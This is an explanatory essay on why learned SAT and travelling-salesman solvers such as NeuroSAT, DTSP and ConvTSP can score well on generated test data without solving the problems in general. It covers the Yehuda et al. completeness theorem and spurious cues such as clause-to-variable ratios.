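# Why high test accuracy can overstate what learned combinatorial solvers can do

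## How learned combinatorial solvers are trained and scored

Combinatorial problems involve choosing from a finite set of options, such as the possible orders in which to visit a list of cities. The number of options usually grows so fast with the size of the problem that no computer can try them all. Classical solvers are exact or heuristic algorithms that people design by hand for a particular problem. They rule out most options early or settle for a good option that may not be the best. Learned solvers are neural networks that researchers train on many instances of the problem to predict answers or build solutions. Papers on learned solvers often report high scores on instances that were not used in training. How well these scores measure the ability to solve the problem depends on how the researchers made those instances.

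### The problems

The satisfiability problem (SAT) is to decide whether a formula over true-or-false variables can be made true. A literal is a variable or its negation. A clause joins literals with "or", and a formula in conjunctive normal form joins clauses with "and". Such a formula is satisfiable if some assignment of truth values makes at least one literal true in every clause. For instance, $(x \lor \neg y) \land (y \lor z)$ is satisfiable because setting $x$ and $z$ to true satisfies both clauses, whatever the value of $y$. The formula $(x \lor y) \land (x \lor \neg y) \land (\neg x \lor y) \land (\neg x \lor \neg y)$ is unsatisfiable because each clause rules out a different one of the four possible assignments.

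In the travelling salesman problem (TSP), a tour visits every city once and returns to the start. The optimisation version is to find the shortest tour, and the decision version is to determine whether there is a tour no longer than a given limit. For example, if four cities are at the corners of a square with sides of length 1, the shortest tour follows the edges and has length 4, while a tour that uses both diagonals has length about 4.83. The answer to the decision version is therefore yes for a limit of 4.1 and no for a limit of 3.9.

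An independent set in a graph is a set of nodes in which no two share an edge. On a chain of five nodes, a–b–c–d–e, the set {b, d} is independent and no other node can be added to it, but the independent set {a, c, e} is larger. The maximum independent set problem is to find the largest such set, and its decision version is to determine whether an independent set of at least a given size exists.

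A decision problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. Examples of such certificates are a satisfying assignment, a short enough tour, and a large enough independent set. A problem belongs to the class coNP if every "no" has such a certificate. No one knows of a kind of certificate for unsatisfiable formulas that is always short. A list of all the failed assignments would prove that a formula is unsatisfiable, but the list doubles in length with each added variable.

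NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP because every problem in NP can be translated into each of them in polynomial time. The decision versions of all three problems above are NP-complete. NP-hard is a wider term that also covers their optimisation versions. A fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would therefore yield fast algorithms for all of them, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026). The P versus NP question, which is still open, asks whether such an algorithm exists. Fortnow believes that none does, but points out that SAT solvers and neural networks could still work well on the instances people care about. Complexity theory alone is therefore not a reason to dismiss a learned solver's good score, and judging that score requires examining the test.

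### NeuroSAT, DTSP and ConvTSP

Three learned solvers come up repeatedly in this literature, all of them graph neural networks (GNNs). A GNN attaches a list of numbers, called an embedding, to each node of a graph. In each round of computation, every node receives messages, which are lists of numbers computed from its neighbours' embeddings, and uses them to update its own embedding. Because the same trained components operate at every node, the network can run on graphs of any size.

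*Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision* (Selsam, Lamm and colleagues, 2018) introduced NeuroSAT, which represents a formula as a graph with one node per literal and one per clause. The small satisfiable formula above becomes six literal nodes and two clause nodes, with an edge from each clause to every literal in it and a special link between each variable and its negation. In each round, the clauses first update their embeddings using those of their literals, and then the literals update theirs using those of their clauses and their negations. After 26 rounds, a final component turns each literal's embedding into a single number, called its vote, and the network predicts satisfiability from the average vote. The only training label for each formula is one bit indicating whether it is satisfiable.

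NeuroSAT correctly classified 85% of the test formulas with 40 variables. It was right on 96% of the unsatisfiable formulas but only 73% of the satisfiable ones. Its votes lean weakly towards "unsatisfiable" until, on some formulas, they shift together to a confident "satisfiable". Selsam and colleagues recovered a satisfying assignment for 70% of the satisfiable formulas by sorting the literals' embeddings into two clusters. This is better evidence than the 85% accuracy, because a model is much less likely to guess 40 truth values correctly by luck than a single bit.

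Prates, Avelar and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Solve NP-Complete Problems*, built the network that later work calls DTSP, for the decision version of the TSP. Each city and each connection between cities has an embedding, and each connection starts with its length and the target cost. After 32 rounds of messages, the network uses each connection's embedding to compute a vote on whether a tour within the target exists. To make the questions, the researchers scattered 20 to 40 cities at random in a square, computed the optimal cost with Concorde, a classical TSP solver, and set one target 2% above the optimum (answer yes) and one 2% below it (answer no). For the four-city square, the targets would be 4.08 and 3.92.

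DTSP correctly answered 80% of 2,048 unseen questions with targets 2% away from the optimum, where random guessing would get 50%. Its accuracy depends heavily on that distance. The same network scored 66% when targets were 1% away and 98% when they were 5% away, and it made almost no mistakes at 10%.

*An Efficient Graph Convolutional Network Technique for the Travelling Salesman Problem* (Joshi, Laurent and Bresson, 2019) introduces ConvTSP, a model for the optimisation version of the problem. Its input is the cities' coordinates, the distances between them and a marker for each city's nearest neighbours. After thirty layers of message passing, the model outputs the probability that the shortest tour directly connects each pair of cities. The likely connections seldom form a tour, because some cities have too many and others too few, so a search procedure uses the probabilities to build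 one. Greedy search starts at one city and always moves to the unvisited city with the most probable connection. Beam search keeps the 1,280 most probable partial tours at each step, and a variant of it picks the shortest of the 1,280 finished tours.

### Where the correct answers come from

Training on this scale takes about a million instances or more, each with its correct answer, or label. Researchers can get these labeled instances in two ways.

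One way to produce labelled instances is to build each one around its answer. A generator can make a satisfiable formula by choosing a truth assignment, then drawing random clauses and keeping only those that the assignment satisfies. It can make an unsatisfiable one by starting with a contradiction, such as the four clauses above, and adding random clauses. This takes almost no time and needs no solver, but it misses some formulas. For example, a generator that always plants the same contradiction will never produce an unsatisfiable formula without it. *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach* (Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster, 2020) proves that every polynomial-time generator of labelled instances for an NP-hard problem has such gaps, provided that NP and coNP differ, as most theorists assume.

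The alternative is to draw instances at random and let a classical solver label them. This can in principle produce any instance, but it is slow. Joshi and colleagues report that the solver Concorde took about 1 millisecond for an instance with 20 cities, 10 milliseconds for 50 cities and 250 milliseconds for 100 cities. Labeling a million 100-city instances would therefore take nearly three days on a single processor thread, and they considered datasets of instances with more than 1,000 cities impractical.

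Recent theory has not changed this. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) recounts how OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis (ETH) in October 2026. ETH is the conjecture that the time to solve SAT with three literals per clause must grow exponentially with the number of variables. But Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the new algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which includes any formula that fits in a computer.

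Labels take a lot of computation to produce, so training sets contain only a tiny fraction of the possible instances. With 40 variables there are about 1.5 million possible clauses of four literals, and hence roughly $10^{858}$ formulas of 200 such clauses. By comparison, NeuroSAT trained on millions of formulas. Placing cities uniformly at random causes a similar problem. Any layout can occur, but a million draws will contain practically none in which all the cities fall into two distant clusters.

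In practice, researchers mix the two methods. For NeuroSAT, Selsam and colleagues added random clauses one at a time, calling the classical solver MiniSat after each, until the formula became unsatisfiable. They then negated one literal in the last clause. The earlier clauses are satisfiable together, and any assignment that satisfies them makes every literal in the original last clause false. The negated literal is therefore true, so the altered formula can be labelled satisfiable without another solver call. The two formulas differ in a single literal, which the researchers intended to stop a model from predicting the answer from crude statistics. For DTSP, each run of Concorde likewise yields two labelled questions. Data augmentation, another common mixture, starts with a small solver-labelled set and enlarges it with altered copies, using only changes that cannot affect the answer.

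Geisler, Sommer and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, describe a choice between "incomplete but efficient" and "complete but inefficient" generators. The theorem of Yehuda and colleagues covers only efficient generators, so it does not strictly apply to NeuroSAT, DTSP or ConvTSP, whose data depended on classical solvers. Geisler and colleagues argue that the same concern applies anyway, because a sufficiently sparse sample resembles one that an efficient generator could have produced. This is plausible, but it is an argument by analogy and needs experimental support.

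### What the scores measure

Solvers for yes-or-no problems are usually scored by clean accuracy, the share of correct answers on unmodified test instances drawn in the same way as the training instances. "Clean" distinguishes this score from accuracy on instances altered to make the solver fail. Geisler and colleagues retrained NeuroSAT and measured a clean accuracy of 89% on formulas with 10 to 40 variables, the same range as in training.

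For optimisation problems the usual score is the optimality gap, the excess cost of the solver's solution as a fraction of the best possible cost:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{c(\text{solver's solution}) - c(\text{best solution})}{c(\text{best solution})}$$

The tour along the diagonals of the square has a gap of (4.83 − 4)/4, or about 21%. For each number of cities, Joshi and colleagues trained a separate network and averaged its gap over 10,000 test maps. They also listed results for classical heuristics, including farthest insertion, a simple rule that repeatedly takes the city farthest from the partial tour and inserts it where it adds the least length.

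| Method | 20 cities | 50 cities | 100 cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvTSP, greedy search | 0.60% | 3.10% | 8.38% |
| ConvTSP, beam search | 0.10% | 0.26% | 2.11% |
| ConvTSP, beam search, shortest tour kept | 0.01% | 0.01% | 1.39% |
| Farthest insertion | 2.36% | 5.53% | 7.59% |

The ConvTSP rows use the same trained networks, so the improvement down the table comes from the search, not from better predictions.

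Training and test instances usually come from the same generator, as they did for the headline scores of all three solvers. This is standard practice in machine learning, and it rules out the trivial explanation that the network memorised individual training instances. DTSP scored 80% on 2,048 questions, so it should score within about two percentage points of 80% on further questions from the same generator.

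People tend to draw broader conclusions from test scores. Prates and colleagues took their result to show that graph neural networks are "powerful enough to solve" NP-complete problems with numerical data. That conclusion assumes that the generator's instances represent the problem as a whole, and that a model could not have reached the same score without solving the problem.

The first assumption fails if the data cover only an easier subproblem. Yehuda and colleagues give the example of finding cliques, groups of nodes that are all connected to one another. Deciding whether a graph has a clique of a given size is NP-complete, but it takes only polynomial time for planar graphs, which can be drawn without crossing edges. If a generator happened to produce only planar graphs, the task would be much easier, and a network could master it yet be useless on other graphs.

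The data may also contain a spurious feature, a property that predicts the label in this dataset but not in general. If all the satisfiable formulas in the dataset are shorter than the unsatisfiable ones, a network can reach 100% accuracy by measuring length, and a test set from the same source will have the same flaw.

Even without such a cue, a simple rule may do well on the test. Farthest insertion comes within 2.4% of the optimum on 20 random cities, so a learned solver with a similar gap would have shown no advantage over a few lines of code. Joshi and colleagues write that learned methods clearly outperform the classical heuristics under greedy search, yet at 100 cities their own network does slightly worse than farthest insertion. It does better only with beam search, which is itself a hand-designed algorithm.

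## Why fast data generators produce an easier problem

Yehuda and colleagues proved that, if NP and coNP differ, any fast generator for an NP-hard problem misses some instances, and the instances it does produce form an easier problem than the original. Both proofs rest on the fact that the random choices that produced an instance also prove that its label is correct.

### Samplers

Complexity theorists treat a decision problem as a set of strings. For SAT, the set $L$ contains every string that encodes a satisfiable formula, and the problem is to decide whether a given string belongs to $L$. A positive sampler for $L$ is a randomised algorithm that takes a length $n$ and outputs a string of that length in $L$, or reports that none exists. A negative sampler does the same for strings outside $L$. A sampler runs one of these two algorithms and outputs the string with its correct label.

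A sampler is efficient if its running time is polynomial in $n$. It is complete if, for every sufficiently large $n$, it has some chance of producing each string of length $n$. No sampler can be both, even though the requirements are lenient. An efficient sampler could still be far too slow to use, and a complete one could produce some instances only once in a trillion years.

Under this definition, a sampler must produce both the instance and its label. Quickly writing down a random formula doesn't count as sampling, because whether the formula is satisfiable is still unknown.

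Suppose a generator makes formulas with three literals per clause. To make a satisfiable formula, it flips a coin to set each variable to true or false. With four variables, the flips might make $w$ and $y$ true and $x$ and $z$ false. The generator then draws random clauses. It keeps $(x \lor y \lor z)$ because $y$ is true, discards $(x \lor \neg y \lor z)$ because all three literals are false, keeps $(\neg w \lor \neg x \lor z)$ because $x$ is false, and continues until it has enough clauses. To make an unsatisfiable formula, it picks three variables and writes all eight possible clauses on them, one for each pattern of negations. Together these clauses rule out every way to set the three variables. The generator then adds random clauses and shuffles the order.

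This generator can produce any satisfiable formula, since it might pick one of the formula's satisfying assignments by coin flips and then draw exactly the formula's clauses. But it can't produce every unsatisfiable formula. Suppose we take the eight clauses on $x$, $y$ and $z$, and replace $(x \lor y \lor z)$ with $(x \lor y \lor w)$ and $(y \lor z \lor \neg w)$. The formula is still unsatisfiable. If $x$, $y$ and $z$ are all false, one new clause requires $w$ to be true and the other requires it to be false, and the seven remaining clauses rule out every other setting of $x$, $y$ and $z$. The generator can never output this formula, because it no longer contains all eight clauses on any three variables. A programmer could add this pattern to the generator, but the theorem implies that no efficient program can cover every such pattern.

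### Why no efficient sampler is complete

The proof starts by supposing the opposite, that someone has an efficient and complete sampler for SAT. Take any unsatisfiable formula.

1. Because the sampler is complete, some sequence of coin flips leads it to output this formula with the label "unsatisfiable".
2. Because the sampler is efficient, the sequence is short. An algorithm that runs for a polynomial number of steps can flip at most a polynomial number of coins.
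3. Anyone who has the formula and the sequence can rerun the sampler with those flips and watch the formula come out with its label. The sampler never mislabels, so this proves that the formula is unsatisfiable.
4. Every unsatisfiable formula therefore has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. (Completeness may fail for some small values of $n$, but there are only finitely many formulas of those lengths, and the checking program can keep them in a table.)

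It does not matter that nobody may know how to find the right sequence of flips. A certificate only has to exist.

Short certificates for all unsatisfiable formulas would make NP and coNP equal. Any problem in coNP has, by definition, short certificates for its "no" answers. Swapping "yes" and "no" gives a problem in NP, which can be translated quickly into SAT. The original problem's "yes" instances then become unsatisfiable formulas, which have short certificates by assumption, so the original problem is also in NP. The supposed sampler therefore cannot exist if NP and coNP differ. The same reasoning works for any NP-complete problem. Yehuda and colleagues derive the theorem from a 1990 result by Sanchis about machines that construct test instances.

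The "no" instances are the obstacle. For SAT, as the example shows, a complete and efficient positive sampler is easy to write. No one knows whether every problem in NP has one, and Sanchis showed that if even one problem does not, then P ≠ NP.

### Why the sampled task is easier

A lemma in the same paper shows that an incomplete generator cannot capture the full difficulty of a problem if it is efficient. For a sampler $S$, let $C(S)$ be the task of recovering the label of an instance that $S$ has produced. If $S$ is efficient, $C(S)$ is in NP ∩ coNP, the class of problems with short certificates for both answers. The certificate is again the sequence of coin flips, because rerunning $S$ with those flips reproduces the instance and its label, whichever label it is.

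In the example generator, the flips behind a satisfiable formula include a satisfying assignment, which is the usual certificate. The flips behind an unsatisfiable formula reveal which three variables appear in the eight conflicting clauses. An arbitrary unsatisfiable formula does not come with this extra help.

Therefore $C(S)$ is not NP-hard unless NP = coNP. If $C(S)$ were NP-hard, a fast procedure could translate every formula into an instance that $S$ can produce, with the same answer. The coin flips that produce the translation of an unsatisfiable formula would then be a short certificate that the formula is unsatisfiable, so NP would equal coNP. This result extends the completeness theorem from NP-complete to NP-hard problems, because a complete sampler would make $C(S)$ as hard as the problem itself.

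For the example generator, the drop in difficulty is much larger than the lemma guarantees. A program can group a formula's clauses by the three variables in them and check whether any group contains all eight patterns of negation. If one does, the formula is unsatisfiable. If none does, the generator must have started from an assignment, so the formula is satisfiable. With 40 variables, the program has at most 9,880 groups to check. It would label every generated formula correctly but wrongly call the nine-clause formula above satisfiable.

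The clique example is similar. Nobody can draw five mutually connected nodes on a flat surface without crossing edges, so a planar graph never has a clique of more than four nodes. If the required size is five or more, the answer is no. Otherwise a computer can check every group of that size, and a graph with 100 nodes has only about 3.9 million groups of four. Checking the size and searching small groups is therefore enough for a perfect score on planar graphs. A general graph with 100 nodes may have a clique of 50, and there are about $10^{29}$ groups of that size.

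The lemma also applies to data augmentation, even if a slow solver labelled the initial set. The certificate for an altered copy is the original instance and the list of changes. The checking program can store the original instances and their labels in a table.

### A problem whose first bit gives the answer away

Yehuda and colleagues also state a more extreme theorem. They describe an NP-hard language $L_0$ for which any efficient sampler produces instances that a program can label correctly with high probability by reading a single bit.

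The construction begins with a language $L_1$ whose strings fast generators almost never produce. It uses a slow generator $P$ and a list of all possible programs. For length $n$, $P$ picks one of the first $g(n)$ programs at random, where $g$ grows without limit but very slowly. It runs that program for about $n^{\sqrt{\log n}}$ steps, which eventually exceeds any polynomial, and pads or trims the output to $n$ bits. For large enough $n$, any given polynomial-time generator is among the first $g(n)$ programs and finishes within the step limit, so $P$ produces each string at least $1/g(n)$ times as often as that generator does.

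A theorem by Itsykson, Knop and Sokolov then gives, for infinitely many lengths, a set of strings that $P$ hits with probability at most $\epsilon(n)$, which shrinks to zero. $L_1$ is the union of these sets. A polynomial-time generator hits $L_1$ with probability at most $g(n)\,\epsilon(n)$, which also shrinks to zero because $g$ grows slowly enough.

The last step puts one more bit in front of each string:

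$$L_0 = \{1u : u \notin L_1\} \cup \{0v : v \in L_1\}$$

In strings from an efficient sampler, the part after the first bit is almost never in $L_1$. A string is therefore nearly always in $L_0$ if it starts with 1 and outside it if it starts with 0. A network could get an almost perfect score by using only the first bit, without learning anything about $L_1$.

The example is contrived. $L_1$ consists of strings chosen because fast generators miss them, and the telltale bit is there by design. The shortcut is also more accurate on the original problem than Yehuda and colleagues suggest when they write that a model relying on it could have arbitrarily low accuracy there. Flipping a fair coin for each bit is itself a fast generator, and it produces all strings of a given length equally often, so $L_1$ can contain only a vanishing fraction of long strings. The first-bit rule is therefore right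 on nearly all long strings, whether or not they came from a sampler.

The proof also has a gap. The theorem needs $L_1$ to be NP-hard, but the published argument never shows this, and there is reason to doubt it. If $L_1$ were NP-hard, a fast procedure could translate satisfiable formulas into members of $L_1$. A generator could then pick an assignment, write a formula that it satisfies and translate the formula, producing a member of $L_1$ every time. The construction is supposed to prevent this. The objection fails only if the translation shrinks nearly all such formulas to very short strings, and the paper does not provide such a translation. The theorem is best treated as unproved, but the completeness theorem and the lemma do not depend on it.

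Yehuda and colleagues conjecture that many NP-hard problems have a milder form of the same defect. Researchers would need experiments to find out whether this holds for the generators they use.

### The assumption that NP and coNP differ

NP ≠ coNP is still an unproved assumption, although AI systems settled several long-standing questions in complexity theory in 2026. P is closed under swapping "yes" and "no" answers, so if P equalled NP, then NP would equal coNP. A proof that NP and coNP differ would therefore also prove P ≠ NP. On 3 December 2026, Fortnow wrote on Computational Complexity that whether P equals NP was an open question.

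The closest result is VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of it in November. It implies that no polynomial number of additions and multiplications is enough to compute the permanent, a certain sum of products of a matrix's entries. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that this does not extend to ordinary computation, because calculations restricted to addition and multiplication could be much weaker. The same post calls the proof the year's most important result in computational complexity so far. A proof that NP equals coNP would surely have ranked higher, so the assumption that they differ does not appear to have been disproved either.

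The refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis does not supply the missing certificates. Computational Complexity reports that the new algorithm runs in a polynomial factor times $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$ time on formulas with $n$ variables and a fixed clause length. A record of its run could certify that a formula is unsatisfiable, but its length could far exceed any polynomial in $n$. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) says that October's other results, including a proof of the unique games conjecture, brought P versus NP no closer to an answer.

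Specialists still expect P and NP to differ. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) put his confidence that they do at 96%. He had lowered it from 97% to 95% after the refutation, then raised it after the VP ≠ VNP result. But even if P ≠ NP were proved, Yehuda and colleagues' theorems would remain conditional, because NP and coNP could still be equal.

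### How far the results reach

A task in NP ∩ coNP can still be very hard. For example, no published algorithm for an ordinary computer can decide in polynomial time whether a whole number $N$ has a prime factor no greater than $k$. For $N = 91 = 7 \times 13$, the answer is yes if $k = 10$ and no if $k = 5$. The list of prime factors certifies either answer, because a computer can quickly multiply the factors, confirm that each is prime and compare the smallest with $k$.

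The easier problem can still be so hard that solving it would be a remarkable achievement. For example, a generator could multiply two large random primes, choose a limit, and write a formula that asks whether the product has a prime factor below that limit. It would know the label because it chose the primes. A network that always answered correctly could find the smaller prime by repeatedly halving the range of possible limits, and so could break encryption schemes such as RSA that rely on factoring being hard. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported in late November that AI had not publicly broken any widely used encryption, although there were rumours of unpublished results.

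The lemma also concerns only the instances that the sampler can produce, and neither it nor the completeness theorem measures how many the sampler misses. A generator that misses one formula at each length is by definition as incomplete as one that misses nearly all of them, and a complete generator could still make a poor test if 99.9% of the formulas it produced were trivial. A low score on generated data is more informative than a high one, because it shows that the network fails on genuine instances of the problem, while a high score doesn't show how the network would do on other instances.

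The instances a fast generator leaves out may not matter to a user. Yehuda and colleagues note that machine learning excels at computer vision even though one form of image matching is NP-complete. The images people want to compare are evidently not the hardest possible ones.

Even a tiny rate of labelling errors can take a generator outside the theorems, which assume that labels are always correct. Suppose a generator writes 400 random clauses of three literals over 40 variables and labels the formula unsatisfiable without checking. Any given assignment satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8, so the chance that at least one of the $2^{40}$ assignments satisfies all 400 clauses is at most

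$$2^{40} \times (7/8)^{400} \approx 7 \times 10^{-12}.$$

The label would be wrong less than once in 100 billion formulas, and the generator could produce every unsatisfiable formula of that size. This works only when there are many clauses per variable, because with fewer clauses, unchecked labels would often be wrong.

The theorems are also asymptotic, meaning they describe what happens as instances grow without limit. Many datasets in this field contain instances with only tens of variables or cities. A formula with 40 variables has about a trillion assignments, which a computer can check one by one if necessary, and a good classical solver usually needs to examine far fewer. The distinction between polynomial and exponential time does not apply at a fixed size. At such small sizes, researchers can draw instances at random and have a solver label them all, as Prates and colleagues did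 for the travelling salesman problem.

The lemma can still apply when a solver produces the labels. If researchers stop the solver after a set number of steps, polynomial in the size of the instance, and discard every instance it has not finished, the procedure is an efficient sampler. The remaining task is solvable in polynomial time, because the same solver with the same limit answers every instance in the dataset. The filter removes the instances that are hard for this solver, which are the ones where a learned solver would be most useful.

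The theorems do not cover training without labels. In reinforcement learning, a network can build a tour of randomly placed cities and be rewarded based on the tour's length. Nobody needs to know the shortest tour, so a fast generator can supply any map. The difficulty returns when researchers measure the optimality gap, because they need to know the best possible cost.

Yehuda and colleagues also allow that a network might learn from few enough instances for a slow solver to label them all. They conjecture that such a network would have to contain some kind of classical solver.

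Geisler and colleagues argue that a sparse, solver-labelled sample could have come from an efficient generator. The same is true of any finite dataset, even a perfectly representative one, because a generator could store the instances and read them out. Unlike data from an incomplete generator, a random sample with solver-made labels gives an unbiased estimate of accuracy on the whole distribution it was drawn from, even if it contains only a few thousand instances.

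Geisler and colleagues make a stronger case about the instances that such a sample leaves out. Training and testing don't show how a network handles instances too rare to appear in the sample, and a pattern that holds for almost every random draw may fail on the instances a user cares about. The theorems don't imply either risk, and the size of each depends on the particular dataset and network.

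## Cues in generated data that give the answer away

Yehuda and colleagues tested their concern about generated data on conjunctive query containment, a problem from database theory. Their network scored 94.2% on test data generated the same way as its training data, but did worse on data generated in other ways. Satisfiability datasets can also produce misleading scores, because simple counts often predict whether a random formula is satisfiable.

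### The query containment experiment

A conjunctive query retrieves every item in a database that meets a list of conditions joined by "and". Suppose a database records who follows whom on a social network. Query A retrieves every person $x$ such that, for some $y$, $x$ follows $y$ and $y$ follows $x$. Query B retrieves every person $x$ who follows some $y$. Whatever the database contains, everyone in A's results is also in B's, so A is contained in B. But B is not contained in A, because people can follow someone who does not follow them back.

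The containment problem is to decide whether one query is contained in another. A is contained in B exactly when the variables of B can be replaced with variables of A, leaving $x$ as it is, so that every condition of B becomes a condition of A. This is easy in the example, because B's only condition is already one of A's. B is not contained in A, because "$y$ follows $x$" would have to become "$x$ follows $y$", which would require replacing $x$. A working replacement is a short certificate for "yes", but finding one can be hard, and the problem is NP-complete. If each query has ten variables besides $x$, there are about 26 billion possible replacements.

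Yehuda and colleagues generated labelled data with the kind of augmentation that their lemma covers. They used a theorem prover, a program that searches for logical proofs, to label a seed set of query pairs. They then made 99 altered copies of each seed, using only rewrites that preserve the label. Renaming a variable throughout a query, for example, cannot affect containment. This method takes little computation, but a million pairs made this way come from only 10,000 independent seeds, so they vary less than a million independent pairs would.

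The network was an LSTM, which reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates an internal memory at each step. It reached the 94.2% accuracy on a test set made by the same procedure. Its accuracy fell when Yehuda and colleagues tested it both on all 537,477,120 pairs of queries below a small size limit and on 250,000 newly generated pairs with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers.

A program that always answers "no" gets more than 90% of the small pairs right, so the score on them needs careful interpretation. A change in the mix of answers can also lower a network's score even if it handles each kind of pair as well as before. A network that is right on every "yes" pair and on 88.4% of "no" pairs scores 94.2% when the answers are evenly split but 89.6% when nine in ten are "no". The balanced set is the clearer test because always answering "no" scores only 50% on it, and with 250,000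 pairs the margin of sampling error is about 0.2 percentage points.

The experiment shows that a test set built by augmentation can overstate accuracy. It does not identify the cue the network used or show that a network trained on better data would have done well. Yehuda and colleagues conclude more broadly that methods which need a dense, uniform sample of instances cannot solve computationally hard problems, but an experiment with one network on one problem gives little support for that.

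### Clause counts in random formulas

For random formulas there is a well-known cue. Any given assignment satisfies a random clause of three literals with probability 7/8, so each added clause makes it less likely that some assignment satisfies them all. With 100 variables and 600 clauses, the expected number of satisfying assignments is

$$2^{100} \times (7/8)^{600} \approx 2 \times 10^{-5},$$

which means that fewer than one formula in 40,000 is satisfiable. With 300 clauses, nearly all are. Large random formulas switch from almost always satisfiable to almost never at about 4.26 clauses per variable, a ratio called the satisfiability threshold.

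A classifier can thus rely on the ratio of clauses to variables alone. If half the formulas in a dataset had three clauses per variable and half had six, the rule "satisfiable if the ratio is below 4.26" would almost always be right. A GNN could easily learn this rule. In NeuroSAT, for example, each literal adds up the messages from the clauses that contain it, so one round of message passing is enough to convey roughly how many clauses there are per variable.

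Bünz and Lamm (2017), in *Graph Neural Networks and Boolean Satisfiability*, tested whether a GNN could learn anything beyond the ratio of clauses to variables. They made three datasets of random formulas with three literals per clause. Every formula in a dataset had the same ratio, and exactly half were satisfiable. Within a dataset, the ratio therefore gives no information about whether a formula is satisfiable.

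| Clauses per variable | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 4.4 | 70.7% | 69.8% |
| 6.6 | 65.7% | 64.4% |
| 10 | 65.9% | 67.3% |

(The original table labels these figures "error", but the text shows that they are accuracies.) The network did learn something other than the ratio. It had not memorised its training formulas, since it did about as well on new ones. It did best on the dataset closest to the threshold, although Bünz and Lamm had thought that formulas far from the threshold would probably be easier to classify, because classical solvers solve them more easily.

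There is a problem with their description of the data. They write that random formulas at the three ratios are satisfiable roughly 90%, 50% and 10% of the time. For a formula with $n$ variables and ten clauses per variable, the probability of being satisfiable is at most

$$\left(2 \times (7/8)^{10}\right)^n \approx 0.53^n.$$

This is about 8% for four variables and less than 0.2% for ten. Either the formulas had only three or four variables, and so at most 16 possible assignments, or the percentages are wrong. If the formulas were that small, an accuracy of 65 to 70% is a weak result.

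Fixing the ratio and balancing the labels does not remove every cue. Satisfiable formulas are very rare at ten clauses per variable, so a researcher might plant them by choosing an assignment and keeping only the clauses it satisfies. The unsatisfiable half could be plain random formulas, which at 40 variables and 400 clauses are almost certain to be unsatisfiable. Both halves have the same ratio, but planting biases which literals appear. A clause on three variables can have eight patterns of negation, and the planted assignment rules out the one that makes all three literals false. Each literal is true under that assignment in four of the seven remaining patterns.

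Each variable appears about 30 times in such a formula. In a planted formula, about 17 of those appearances agree in sign with the hidden assignment and 13 disagree, while in a random formula the average is 15 of each sign. The difference is too small to show in a single variable. But by a rough calculation, a rule that measures the imbalance between signs for each variable and averages it over all 40 would classify about 85% of the formulas correctly. It would do this without looking at which literals appear together in a clause.

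Counts like these are also informative in formulas without a planted solution. In *Improving SAT-solving with Machine Learning*, Wu (2017) predicted whether random formulas with 300 variables were satisfiable using logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of features into a probability. The method reached 70% accuracy with only ten features, including the ratio of clauses to variables, five statistics on the balance between positive and negated appearances, and two taken from a linear programming relaxation, an easier version of the problem that allows fractional truth values. Wu reports that Xu, Hoos and Leyton-Brown had reached the same accuracy in 2012 on hard formulas near the threshold.

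Wu also tested formulas in which 4% of the variables already had random values, and accuracy rose to 78%. Setting a variable removes some clauses and shortens others, so these formulas differ more in ways that the features capture. Random settings also make more of the formulas unsatisfiable, which raises the score of a program that always answers "unsatisfiable". It is hard to tell how much of the improvement reflects better prediction without knowing that score.

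These studies use different formulas, so their scores are not directly comparable. Still, a GNN that gets 70% of random formulas right may have learned nothing more complex than a weighted sum of ten features. Such features carry real information about random formulas, but they are spurious in the sense that their relationship to the answer can disappear in formulas from another source. For instance, a formula that encodes a scheduling problem can have any ratio and any balance of signs whether or not a schedule exists.

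### The SR generator and its matched pairs

Selsam and colleagues point out that it is easy to construct datasets in which crude statistics predict satisfiability perfectly, and that a network trained on one would be unlikely to work on other data. They therefore designed SR, the generator for NeuroSAT's training data, to produce pairs of formulas that have opposite labels but differ only in the sign of one literal in the last clause.

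The clauses vary in length and average a little over four literals. Only a few have two literals, because many such clauses would make the formulas too easy.

Selsam and colleagues write that the two formulas in an SR pair differ "by negating only a single literal occurrence in a single clause", and Mojžíšek, Hůla and colleagues (2025) describe the generator the same way in *Neural Approaches to SAT Solving*. Some writers instead describe the satisfiable formula as missing the last clause. That would leave a cue, because satisfiable formulas would be one clause shorter on average, but a weak one for a network that sees one formula at a time. If the number of clauses varied between pairs with a standard deviation of 20, counting clauses would give the right answer only about 51% of the time.

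Flipping a single literal removes even that cue. A rule that uses only properties shared by the two formulas in a pair must give both the same answer, so it is right about one and wrong about the other, and its accuracy over complete pairs is exactly 50%. These shared properties include the number of variables, the number of clauses, the clause lengths, and which variables appear together. The balance of positive and negative literals does change, but only by one literal out of roughly a thousand in the formula.

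Mojžíšek and colleagues measured how many clauses a random assignment leaves unsatisfied in SR formulas with 40 variables. This crude statistic averaged 21.6 for satisfiable formulas and 21.0 for unsatisfiable ones. A random assignment leaves a clause of $k$ literals unsatisfied with probability $1/2^k$, so the expected number depends only on the clause lengths, which are the same for both formulas in each pair. The small difference in the averages is what one would expect from chance.

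Matched pairs also make a high score more informative. NeuroSAT answered "satisfiable" for 73% of the satisfiable test formulas and about 4% of the unsatisfiable ones, so it must have given different answers to the two formulas in at least 69% of the pairs. The formulas in each pair differ only in the sign of one literal, so a rule based on overall counts could not reliably tell them apart.

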